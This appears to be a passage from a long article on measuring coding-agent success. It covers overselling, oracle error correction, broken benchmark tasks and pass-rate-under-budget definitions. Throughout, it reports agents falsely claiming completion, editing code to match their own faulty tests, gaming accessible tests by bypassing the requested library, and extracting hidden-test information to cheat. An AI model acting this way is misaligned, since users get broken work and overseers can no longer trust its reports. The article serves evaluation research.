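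|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long software tasks (*Multi-step SWE*) | 52% | 43% | 1.4 |
| Research code (Wang and colleagues) | 33% | At most 49% | At most 1.7 |
| Hard command-line tasks (Park) | 84% | At most 17% | 0.96 |
| Customer service (Advani) | 36% | Unknown | Unknown |
| AppWorld, stated results only (Advani) | 76% | 29% | 1.3 |

The first column doesn't reliably show which agents are more honest. The 33% for research code is low mainly because 79 of the 181 failures hit a limit before the agent ended the run. Among failures where the agent ended the run itself, the share was 59%. The likelihood ratio in that row also covers only runs that agents ended. The ratios in the last column vary less across the sets of runs. In all four sets where the ratio can be calculated, a claim of completion did little to separate good work from bad.

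### Real coding sessions

Developers who use coding agents every day may find these figures hard to believe. *SWE-chat* is a growing collection of sessions in which open-source developers used agents on their own projects. It held about 6,000 sessions and more than 63,000 user prompts when its creators described it. Researchers later examined 8,600 transcripts from *SWE-chat* and their own internal work for what they called overselling, and found severe cases in 1.8% of the *SWE-chat* sessions.

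An agent oversells when its message would lead a reasonable user to think the work is more complete, or better tested, than the evidence in the transcript supports. Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript against written rules. The researchers had refined these rules by reading cases themselves and by having a second model argue against the severe verdicts.

The 1.8% is lower than the benchmark rates partly because it is a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent succeeded or never claimed to have finished. The 616 false successes in customer service, for example, are 36% of failures but only 6% of conversations. The denominator doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because the false clean claims in *Multi-step SWE* are still about 34% of all steps.

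The 1.8% also includes only severe cases, in which the agent misled the user blatantly or persistently, or the claim had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production. In one less severe case, an agent added a link to a website's sidebar and listed it under "Verified working", though it had seen only a redirect to the sign-in page. The claim was probably true, because the agent had written the link and successfully deployed the code, but it hadn't verified that the link worked.

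The most important difference is how the researchers decided whether a claim was true. A benchmark runs hidden tests, whereas the judge of the real sessions had only the transcript, and its rules excused an agent for not reporting something it clearly couldn't have known. Suppose an agent misunderstands a specification, writes tests that contain the same misunderstanding, sees them pass and reports that they pass. Hidden tests would expose the false completion, but the agent's claim would match the evidence in the transcript, so the judge would have no reason to flag it.

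Both kinds of figure could be true of the same agent. For example, a hypothetical agent takes part in 1,000 sessions and gets the work wrong in 200 of them. In 100 of those 200, it reports success without any warning. In 60 of the 100, nothing in the transcript reveals the problem. The other 40 contain a failed command or some other sign that the agent ignored, and 18 of those are severe. The agent has falsely reported success in 50% of its failures, and a study of its transcripts would find severe overselling in 1.8% of its sessions.

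Overselling can also occur without a false completion, as when an agent whose code is perfect says that it ran tests it never ran.

The 1.8% figure probably underestimates severe overselling, because the rules resolved doubtful cases in the agent's favour and the researchers found misleading omissions hard to detect. False completions may well be less common in ordinary use than on benchmarks, since everyday tasks are likely to be easier than benchmark tasks chosen because agents fail them. But the study can't show how much less common, because it didn't test the finished code.

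### Tests that repeat the agent's mistake

Agents rarely report success without checking anything. In *DeployBench*, agents ended 102 failed runs themselves, and in 86 of them they had made a meaningful check, such as running a script or program from the paper's code. In Turing's trials, 65.4% of failures ended with the agent running its own checks, reading them as passed and declaring success. Park and *Multi-step SWE* give similar explanations for why the checks didn't help.

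An agent that misreads the task builds the misreading into both its code and its tests. The tests check whether the code does what the agent intended, so they will often catch ordinary bugs but won't catch the misreading. Rerunning them, or writing more from the same reading, doesn't expose the error.

An agent's own test can cause a mistake as well as miss one, as happened with a mail server in *Multi-step SWE*. Mail programs use the MOVE command to tell the server which messages to move and which folder to put them in. The agent, Qwen 3.8 Max, had the command's official specification in its workspace, but it had written a test with these two items in the wrong order, and it changed the server to match the test.

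One of Turing's tasks involved a program that splits its work among parallel processes. The program had to produce the same output however the work was divided. The agent ran it 100 times and accurately reported that all 100 outputs were identical, but the work was divided the same way in every run. When the verifier divided the work differently, the output changed.

An agent's check can also be correct but too weak. In *DeployBench*, GPT-5.3-Codex had to set up the code for AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently. It tested the method's library on a toy model and reported SUCCESS when the test passed. The verifier then ran the AdaLoRA paper's training script, which stopped immediately because a required package was missing. Wang and colleagues call this "self-validation drift", meaning the agent checked a different or easier target than the one the task set.

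Self-testing can raise an agent's success rate even though passing and failing trials in Turing's data were equally likely to include a check. Suppose an agent writes 100 first drafts, of which 40 are right, 30 have ordinary bugs and 30 misread the task. Its tests catch all the ordinary bugs, and it fixes them. Now 70 programs are right and 30 are wrong, but all 100 pass its tests. Testing has raised the success rate from 40% to 70%, yet the test results can't be used to tell which finished programs are right. The failures that remain are mostly ones that the agent's tests can't detect.

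### How well the evidence supports this explanation

The reports, the verifiers' results, the commands that agents ran and the time they had left are all recorded. In cases like the mail server, the content of the faulty test is recorded too. The claim that misreadings of this kind cause most false completions is an inference, with much weaker evidence.

Park attributes 38.4% of the failures to misreading the problem. That percentage depends mostly on how Turing chose its tasks, because Park classified each failure by comparing the verifier's result with the task's trap. Apart from a small category for undelivered work, the categories cover 18, 13, 10 and 4 tasks. These add up to exactly 45, so each task appears to have had one main failure type. A set with more misreading traps would have produced a higher percentage.

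Even on these figures, shared misreading explains only some of the failures. Another 28.8% left out a requirement that the task stated, and 22.1% missed a stated numerical target. In one forecasting task, the agent correctly reported that its file had 2,400 rows, no missing values and sensible levels. But the task also set a limit on the forecast error, which the agent never calculated. The outcome doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the task or read the requirement correctly and failed to check it.

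*Multi-step SWE* supports the explanation by comparing passing and failing runs of the same step. The passing runs tended to check their work against something the agent hadn't written. For software that encrypts internet connections, a successful Opus 5.5 run built an existing suite of conformance tests and fixed the bugs they revealed, while an unsuccessful Gemini 4 Argon run tested only against one widely used program. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the two runs used different models, and an agent that builds an outside test suite may also be more careful in other ways. To establish the cause, researchers would need to give independent tests to a random subset of runs. Park proposes several forms of independent checking but doesn't test them.

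In other *Multi-step SWE* failures, the agent had evidence that something was wrong but dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because code from the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. In another run, Fable 5.1's own checking tool flagged 11 parts of the code, and the agent judged them acceptable.

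In the AppWorld runs, the actions most typical of a false success were repeated requests to read information, such as past payments, with no request that would change anything. These agents seem to have claimed changes they never tried to make, which has little to do with faulty tests. In the 26% of failed steps in *Multi-step SWE* where the agent named an unresolved problem, it stopped anyway, so a better test might not have kept it working.

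## What passing the oracle does and does not establish

The rates so far are based on the assumption that the oracle's verdict is correct. But hidden tests can pass incorrect work or fail correct work, and even accurate tests cover only part of what a user wants.

### The tests, the request and the user

Passing the hidden tests does not directly show that a patch does what the issue requested or that a user would accept it into their project, though the wording of benchmark scores may suggest otherwise. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the page for a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, calls a task "resolved" if the patch fixes the bug or adds the feature without breaking anything else. In practice, the evaluator treats both conditions as met when the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass.

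A false accept occurs when incorrect work passes the oracle. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a SWE-bench Verified task in which Django, a framework for building websites, sends a database password to another program. The password must be text, so the human fix converts it first. The hidden test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

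A false reject occurs when the oracle rejects correct work. In one SWE-bench Pro task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. An agent that followed the description would fail the test.

Some benchmarks test more of the request. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds a second set of tests for constraints that a code reviewer would enforce. Four models produced 644 patches that passed the ordinary functional tests and would have counted as successes on those tests alone, but 221 of them (34.3%) failed the constraint tests.

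### Whether maintainers would merge passing patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published the most direct evidence on whether users would accept work that passes the tests. It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, the most recent being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The hidden tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed 31.

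Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 35 percentage points below the benchmark score before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment.

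The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject acceptable AI patches as often as acceptable human ones. METR notes that the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches. If so, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks their projects normally run, and the agents could not revise their patches after criticism the way a human contributor would. METR therefore doesn't claim that these agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

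Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the issue or broke other code, and these are clearly false accepts. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, although these patches may have done exactly what the issue asked. The rejection rate therefore isn't an estimate of how often the tests pass broken code.

For its *Research Update*, an earlier and smaller study, METR had its own staff review 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four of which had passed the hidden tests. Only one of those four lacked core functionality, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and none was ready to merge. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing patch, on tasks that had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours, so a patch that isn't ready to merge can still save its user time.

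### Correcting a pass rate for the oracle's errors

If an evaluator knows how often the oracle is wrong, they can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Let p be the share of runs whose work is really good, and suppose the oracle passes a share s of good work and a share f of bad work. The observed pass rate q is then

q = sp + f(1 − p)

The first term is the good work that passes and the second is the bad work that passes. Collecting the terms in p gives q = f + (s − f)p, and so

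p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With q = 60%, s = 95% and f = 20%, p is 0.40/0.75, or 53%. Out of 100 runs, about 53 produce good work, and about 51 of those pass. About 47 produce bad work, and about 9 of those pass.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who proposed it in 1978 for imperfect tests such as screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same formula in terms of sensitivity (s) and specificity (1 − f). The evaluator must define "good" before using the formula. Tests that accurately detect whether a patch fixes the bug may be poor at predicting whether a maintainer would merge it, so s and f will differ between the two definitions.

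The answer depends heavily on the error rates. For an observed pass rate of 60%:

| Good work that passes (s) | Bad work that passes (f) | True success rate (p) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 10% | 59% |
| 95% | 20% | 53% |
| 95% | 40% | 36% |
| 80% | 20% | 67% |

In the last row, the oracle rejects so much good work that the agent is better than its score.

Dividing by s − f also magnifies chance variation in q. If s − f is 0.75, a 3-point error in q becomes a 4-point error in p, and if s − f is 0.40, it becomes a 7.5-point error. Uncertainty about s and f makes p more uncertain still. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have long warned against applying the correction indiscriminately. If q is lower than f, the formula gives a negative success rate, which would usually mean that the assumed f is wrong for those runs.

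Agent A's oracle-verified success rate was 47%. If s = 95% and f = 20%, its true rate would be 36%. About 13 of its 47 passing runs would be bad work, and about 2 of its 53 failing runs would be good work. So the oracle would have wrongly failed at most 2 of the 30 runs counted as false completions. But as many as 13 of the 40 claims counted as correct could be false, which would reduce claim precision from 57% to 39%.

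### Why the error rates are hard to know

To measure s and f, an evaluator needs samples of good and bad work sorted by a check more reliable than the oracle. If such a check were easy to run, the evaluator would use it as the oracle. Most audits therefore examine only the patches that passed and count the bad ones. This gives the share of passing patches that are bad, which is a different number from f.

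Yu and colleagues used a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, targeting relevant code that the existing tests never ran and deliberately faulty patches that the existing tests passed. They regraded 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top agents on the leaderboard, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. That figure is the share of passing patches that are bad, so it is not comparable to f, the share of bad patches that pass. In the earlier example f was 20%, but 9 of the 60 passing runs were bad, or about 16% before rounding the counts.

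An evaluator who can audit their own runs doesn't need s or f. If a is the share of passing work that is bad and b is the share of failing work that is good, then

p = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

In the same example, a is 15.6% and b is 6.7%, which again gives 53%. But a and b depend on how often the agent succeeds, so values measured on one agent's runs may not apply to another's.

The value of f for one agent also may not hold for another. Yu and colleagues' scores give a rough estimate of f for individual agents if we assume that the new tests are always right and that the original tests never rejected correct work. The estimate is the drop in an agent's score divided by the share of tasks it fails under the new tests.

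| Agent | Original tests | Stronger tests | Estimated f |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 16.6/37.8 = 44% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 12.0/34.6 = 35% |

TRAE fell from first on the original leaderboard to fifth, while live-SWE-agent rose from second to first. Correcting both scores with the same s and f could not have revealed this change in order, because p always rises with q.

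The new tests also have errors. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that depended on details of the human fix. They revised or removed those tests. They describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, not the share of good patches that the tests reject. When Yu and colleagues left out the 53 tasks, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches.

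A mismatch of units also limits the correction in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that monitor transaction agents. The study measured how many kinds of fault the monitor detected, but the correction required the share of faulty conversation turns the monitor detected, so the study treats its corrected figures only as a rough illustration.

There is less evidence on false rejects. For *SWE-Duel* (2026), two of the researchers examined 50 bug fixes that had passed every other test but failed the hidden test for the bug. Three were legitimate repairs, which puts the false-reject rate among such failures at about 6% (95% interval 2% to 16%), and two more were ambiguous. METR's maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues and found valid patches for only one issue. Both samples are too small to settle the rate.

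Stricter tests can lower s as well as f. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measured how well tests written by coding agents separate correct patches from incorrect ones. The configuration that caught the most incorrect patches rejected 88.6% of them but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. If an evaluator used tests with those error rates as an oracle, an agent with a true success rate of 53% would score about 32%.

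Error rates also vary between benchmarks. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) submitted 216 passing patches to the official judge of LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and the judge rejected 4 (1.85%). The patches repaired short programs that were already nearly correct, which may leave less room for errors that the tests miss.

An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. Some of these tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of all the airline tasks because it left the records unchanged, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%.

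If empty responses never count as good work, p is zero and the observed rate equals f, so f is 38% for this agent. An evaluator who assumed the 20% from the earlier example would estimate its true success rate at 24%. Zhu and colleagues set two requirements for a benchmark. "Outcome validity" means that a positive result shows the task was done, and "task validity" means that only an agent with the intended ability can do the task. They consider the empty-response problem a failure of task validity. Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, written for benchmark builders, therefore covers task design as well as grading.

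### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

Faulty tasks are common even in prominent coding benchmarks. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher then made the final decision, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, experienced software engineers reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, and classified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. The estimate may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter hadn't flagged.

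Some of the flaws lower scores and others raise them. Some tests cause false rejects because they demand a particular implementation or enforce requirements that the task description omits. Descriptions that point to the wrong behaviour can also cause false rejects. Other tests cause false accepts because they cover too little of the requested feature. The engineers named low coverage as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents named it for 4.1%. The 30% figure therefore doesn't show how far an agent's score is off, or in which direction.

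Agents can still score above 70%. The best pass rate that OpenAI cites is 80.3%, so that model failed 19.7% of the tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks it passed make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark, or 14% by the engineers' count. Some of those passes may be false accepts. In others, the agent may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the original solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

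### When the agent can run the oracle

Most coding benchmarks use the oracle only for scoring. If the agent can run the oracle during its work, it can also use the results to decide what to fix and when to stop. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) compared these arrangements in *Building to the Test*.

GitHub Copilot's command-line agent was given a working data table built with React, a toolkit for web interfaces, and had to rebuild it with another toolkit, Angular, as a library of components that other developers could reuse. A set of 222 hidden tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's. Because a component does nothing until a page uses it, the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to call the library.

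In the first of three conditions, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see each test's name and result, but not the tests' code. Its instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition gave the same access but removed that warning and some other guidance. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made three runs in every condition.

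The researchers also checked whether the demonstration page used the library for selecting, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column counts runs in which the library lacked at least one of these functions or the page used its own copy instead.

| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---:|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
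| None | GPT-5.5 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with warning | GPT-5.5 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without warning | GPT-5.5 | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access all scored at least 221, but 7 of them bypassed the library in some way, as did 4 of the 8 runs with a perfect score. Agents without the tests built incomplete but genuine libraries, while agents with the tests often built a page that behaved correctly and neglected the library they had been asked for.

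To check whether a library was used, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of it and ran the tests again. In one perfect run by GPT-5.5, all 29 resizing tests still passed after they disabled the library's resizing code. In a perfect run by Claude, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

This is good evidence that the problem can occur, but a single task can't show how common it is. The comparison is also imperfect. The researchers had to write the demonstration pages for the agents without access, which built none, and the instructions in the two conditions with access differed in more than the warning.

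Using an oracle to decide when the agent stops also changes what claim precision measures. If the agent reports completion only after its work passes the oracle, nearly all its claims will be correct by that oracle, whether or not the agent can judge its own work. Developers may want such a check to reject bad claims during a run, but the evaluator then needs a separate oracle to score the work. In this experiment, the separate oracle was the inspection of the library.

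### Requiring every check or averaging them

An oracle often consists of many checks, and the evaluator has to decide how to combine them. In *GAMEASG-BENCH*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 47 complete browser games. First-level checks inspect the code, and second-level checks play the game in a browser. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, passed an average of 93.2% of the second-level checks in each game, but only 26 of its 47 games (55.3%) passed every required check.

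Zhang and colleagues call this stricter measure "strict task success". The game must exist, complete its evaluation and pass every required check. The required checks include all the first-level ones and the second-level ones for launching the game and for its core features, but not those for extra features.

Each game has about 21 required checks, and GPT-6 Astra passed roughly 95.2% of them. If its failures had been spread randomly across the checks, only about 36% of its games would have passed everything (0.952²¹). The actual figure was higher, probably because several failures often occurred in the same game.

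The choice between the two measures can change which agent looks better. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged higher than Claude Opus 5 on the second-level checks (91.3% against 90.4%), but fewer of its games passed every required check (21 against 24).

Averaging the results of the checks can make an unusable game look nearly finished. In one of GPT-6 Astra's games, the player serves restaurant customers by dragging with the mouse or a finger. Dragging didn't work, though nearly everything else did. Requiring a game to pass every check is therefore closer to what a player would accept.

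Requiring a game to pass every check also makes the score more sensitive to faulty checks. If each of 21 checks independently rejected 1% of good games, about 19% of good games would fail at least one, so s would be about 81% even if every game were good. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that a working reference version of every game passed all the required checks. This rules out checks that no game could pass, but a check could still reject a good game built in a different way. The average is still useful for showing how close the failed games came to passing.

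### Counting runs that cheat

A run can also pass because the agent exploited the evaluation. METR (2026) found this when measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

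| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Exclude | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and there were few of those to begin with. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take 16 hours or longer.

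How the evaluator counts cheating runs also affects an ordinary pass rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 50 pass honestly, 20 pass by cheating and 30 fail. Its pass rate is 50% if the cheating runs count as failures, 62.5% if the evaluator excludes them, and 70% if they count as successes.

Counting cheating runs as failures is the best default for measuring how often the agent does the work as asked. It can understate ability, because an agent that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly. Excluding these runs amounts to assuming the agent would have solved those tasks as often as the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. Counting them as successes measures only whether the agent can satisfy the oracle. Undetected cheating also counts as success, so even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on how well METR detected cheating.

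### Whether a flawed oracle is better than the agent's word

If almost a third of a prominent benchmark's tasks are broken, a sceptic could reasonably ask why evaluators should trust the tests over the agent.

A pass is usually more informative than a claim. The likelihood ratio of a pass is s/f, which is 4.75 when s is 95% and f is 20%, while the ratio for a clean claim in *Multi-step SWE* was 1.4. But with the f of 44% estimated for TRAE, the ratio for a pass would be at most 2.3, about the same as the 2.2 for Claude Opus 5.5's clean claims. The comparison is rough because these ratios come from different tasks and the ones for claims themselves rely on an oracle.

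More importantly, the tests don't depend on the agent's report. An agent that claimed success on every task would have a self-declared success rate of 100%, but its claims wouldn't change the test results.

Other researchers can also find and correct an oracle's errors, because they can run new tests on stored patches. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes one careful method. Models from two families judged whether passing patches were correct and had to supply scripts demonstrating any fault they reported. The researchers ran these scripts on the original code, the human fix and the suspect patch. They confirmed 484 false accepts and wrote new tests that reject 264 of them. They left another 172 patches undetermined because both families called them incorrect but no script proved it. Researchers can also check an agent's claims, but only with an independent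 test of the work, which is another oracle.

The sceptic's objection is stronger when the agent can influence the verdict, by extracting the hidden tests or adjusting its work until they pass. Publishing only a final score makes such problems hard to notice. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, any hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks.

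## Pass rate under a fixed budget: three definitions

Even with a perfect oracle, a pass rate is ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies the agent's budget and, when the agent edits its work throughout the run, which version to test. Pass@budget appears to have no standard definition, although researchers have measured the share of runs or tasks that pass within a budget B in several ways since at least 2019.

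### Earlier measures

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that translates pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in plain English, into C++. The system had up to 100 candidate translations for each line and tried combinations of them, starting with the most probable. Each trial compiled a program and ran it on the public tests. The search stopped when a program passed those tests or the trials ran out, and the final program also had to pass hidden tests to be accepted. The "success rate at B" is the share of examples for which the system produces an accepted program within B trials. It was about 25% for the most probable translation alone and 44.7% for the best search method with 100 trials.

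The best method depended on B. One method used a trained classifier to guess which line had caused a compiler error and did best up to about 1,500 trials. Another used extra compilations to locate the error more reliably. Each of those counted as a trial, so this method did best only at larger budgets. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) uses the same kind of budget for its search on the same data.

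Counting trials works less well when some use many more tokens than others. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) studied models that read an error message, explained the fault and rewrote the program. Because the explanations also used tokens, the researchers defined pass@t, which pairs a method's average pass rate with the average number of tokens it generates.

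In pass@t, t is the average number of tokens used per task, so a single run can use more than t. Suppose a method solves half its tasks with 1,000 tokens each and the other half with 9,000. Its pass@t is 100% at t = 5,000, but it would solve only half the tasks if the harness stopped every run at 5,000 tokens. *Dr. Boot* (2025) describes pass@t as the pass rate against the total number of tokens sampled, and a reader could easily mistake that total for a cap.

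Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, did use a cap. They compared large and small versions of Code Llama, a model for writing code, by letting each generate as many complete programs as it could within the same amount of computation:

pass_flops@f = pass@k, where k is the largest number of programs the model can generate within f

Here f counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a model. The 70-billion-parameter version needed about ten times as many FLOPs per program as the 7-billion one, so the smaller model got about ten attempts for each attempt by the larger. On two sets of short Python problems, the two smaller versions beat the two larger ones at every budget, by up to 15%.

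This result depended on using the tests to select a correct program. When Hassid and colleagues had models rank the small model's programs without tests, the top-ranked program did worse than a single program that a larger model produced, within the same total budget, by always choosing the most probable next token.

An agent's budget can limit both the number of attempts and the length of each one. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define a measure with both limits. For a given problem,

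PASS@(k, T) = Pr(at least one of k independent runs is correct)

where each run may interact with its environment at most T times. To estimate it, the evaluator makes n runs at limit T, with n at least k, and counts the c_T runs that are correct:

estimate of PASS@(k, T) = 1 − C(n − c_T, k) / C(n, k)

This is the usual pass@k formula, applied separately at each T. If fewer than k runs fail, the estimate is 1. At T = 0 the agent has no tools, and the measure becomes ordinary pass@k.

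Zhai and colleagues tested it on mathematics and on question answering, where the agent had a search tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to search for the director and then for the nationality. They argue that no number of attempts with one search each can make up for the missing second search.

They also argue that PASS@(k, T) can't fall as T grows, because a run that succeeds within a short limit would also succeed within a longer one. That is true if the agent behaves the same way under both limits. But they made a separate set of 64 runs per problem for each T, so the measured rate can fall by chance.

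These measures also differ in what counts as success. Zhai and colleagues require a correct final answer, while Hassid and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the programs passes. This matters for coding agents because their work can pass, break and pass again within a single run.

### The three versions in symbols

For run number i, let

- W_i(b) be the work as it stands when the run has consumed b
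- e_i be the amount consumed when the run ends
- d_i be the amount consumed when the agent reports completion, or infinity if it never does
- V(w) be 1 if the oracle passes the work w, and 0 if it fails it.

The three versions of success within budget B are then

**Declared-and-verified by B:** D_i(B) = 1 if d_i ≤ B and V(W_i(d_i)) = 1, otherwise 0

**State at B:** S_i(B) = V(W_i(min(B, e_i)))

**Ever passed by B:** E_i(B) = 1 if V(W_i(b)) = 1 for some b ≤ min(B, e_i), otherwise 0

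The expression min(B, e_i) covers runs that end before the budget runs out. The pass rate for each version is its average over all runs.

In an example run, the work first passes at $3, an edit breaks it at $5, another edit repairs it at $7, and the agent reports completion at $9.

| Budget | Declared-and-verified | State at B | Ever passed |
|---:|---|---|---|
| $2 | No | No | No |
| $4 | No | Yes | Yes |
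| $6 | No | No | Yes |
| $8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| $10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why the order never changes

On the same recorded runs, the declared-and-verified rate can't be higher than the state-at-B rate, which can't be higher than the ever-passed rate.

To see why, note that a report of completion ends the run, so d_i = e_i whenever the agent makes one. If D_i(B) = 1, the run ended within the budget, and its state at B is the finished work that the oracle passed. So S_i(B) = 1. If S_i(B) = 1, then at least one state reached by B passes, so E_i(B) = 1. For every run,

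D_i(B) ≤ S_i(B) ≤ E_i(B)

and the averages must follow the same order.

The declared-and-verified rate can't fall as B grows, because a correct report made within $5 was also made within $10. The ever-passed rate can't fall either, since a larger budget only adds states that might pass. The state-at-B rate can fall, as it does between $4 and $6 in the table, because a larger budget gives the agent time to break working code.

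The proof assumes that the oracle always gives the same result for the same work, which isn't true of tests that fail at random. It also assumes that the run stops at the report. If the harness lets an agent continue after a correct report and the agent then breaks its work, the declared-and-verified rate can exceed the state-at-B rate. The order and the trends hold only within one set of recorded runs. If an evaluator runs the agent again at each budget, the results vary by chance, and it may work differently under a different limit.

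For some systems, the three definitions give the same pass rate. In *SPoC*, an accepted program must pass the public tests, and the search ends at the first program that passes them, so the system can't find an acceptable program and then lose it.

### What each version measures

Agent A made 100 runs with a budget of $10 each, and 53 of them ended with work that failed the oracle. Suppose the work in five of those 53 had passed before the agent broke it.

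| Version | Rate at $10 | Runs that count |
|---|---:|---|
| Declared-and-verified | 40% | 40 correct reports of completion |
| State at B | 47% | The same 40, plus 2 where the agent reported failure and 5 that ran out of budget |
| Ever passed | 52% | The same 47, plus 5 where the agent broke passing work |

The declared-and-verified rate measures how much good work a user will receive if they accept every report of completion and discard everything else. Agent A's user would receive 40 good results and 30 bad ones. The rate doesn't show the bad ones, so evaluators should publish claim precision with it.

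The state-at-B rate is the pass rate when a harness submits the work from every run, either when the run ends or at the cutoff, whatever the agent reports. With Agent A, the harness would submit 47 good results and 53 bad ones. This measure suits a team that tests all the work anyway.

The ever-passed rate is the pass rate that a perfect stopping rule could have achieved by ending each run the first time the work would pass the oracle. No rule that only chooses when to stop these runs can do better, and researchers can replay recorded runs to see how close a real rule comes. The agent might exceed this rate if different instructions or better feedback led it to write different code.

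The 7-point gap between the first two rates comes from runs where the final work passed but the agent didn't declare it finished. The 5-point gap between the last two comes from runs where the work passed at some point and the agent later broke it. In 48 runs the work never passed, so a better stopping rule wouldn't help there.

The ever-passed rate is the hardest to measure, because the evaluator has to save the work repeatedly during each run and test every saved copy. If the copies are saved too far apart, the evaluator may miss a brief period in which the work passed. But testing more copies gives a faulty oracle more chances to pass bad work. If an oracle had an independent 2% chance of passing each of 20 bad copies, it would pass at least one in 33% of such runs (1 − 0.98²⁰). The real chances are probably not independent, since successive copies share most of their code, but wrongly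 passing a copy can still only raise the ever-passed rate.

### Tokens, money, steps or time

The ranking of two agents can depend on what the budget counts. In *SWE-Effi*, Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025) ran five harnesses with three models on 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified. They recorded the tokens, the model's response time, and the computing time the harness used for work such as editing files and running tests. The table gives the averages per issue for three of the harnesses, all running Qwen3-32B.

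| Harness | Tokens read and written | Harness computing time | Model time | Issues resolved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agentless | 67,400 | 728 s | 209 s | 48% |
| AutoCodeRover | 75,900 | 35 s | 106 s | 38% |
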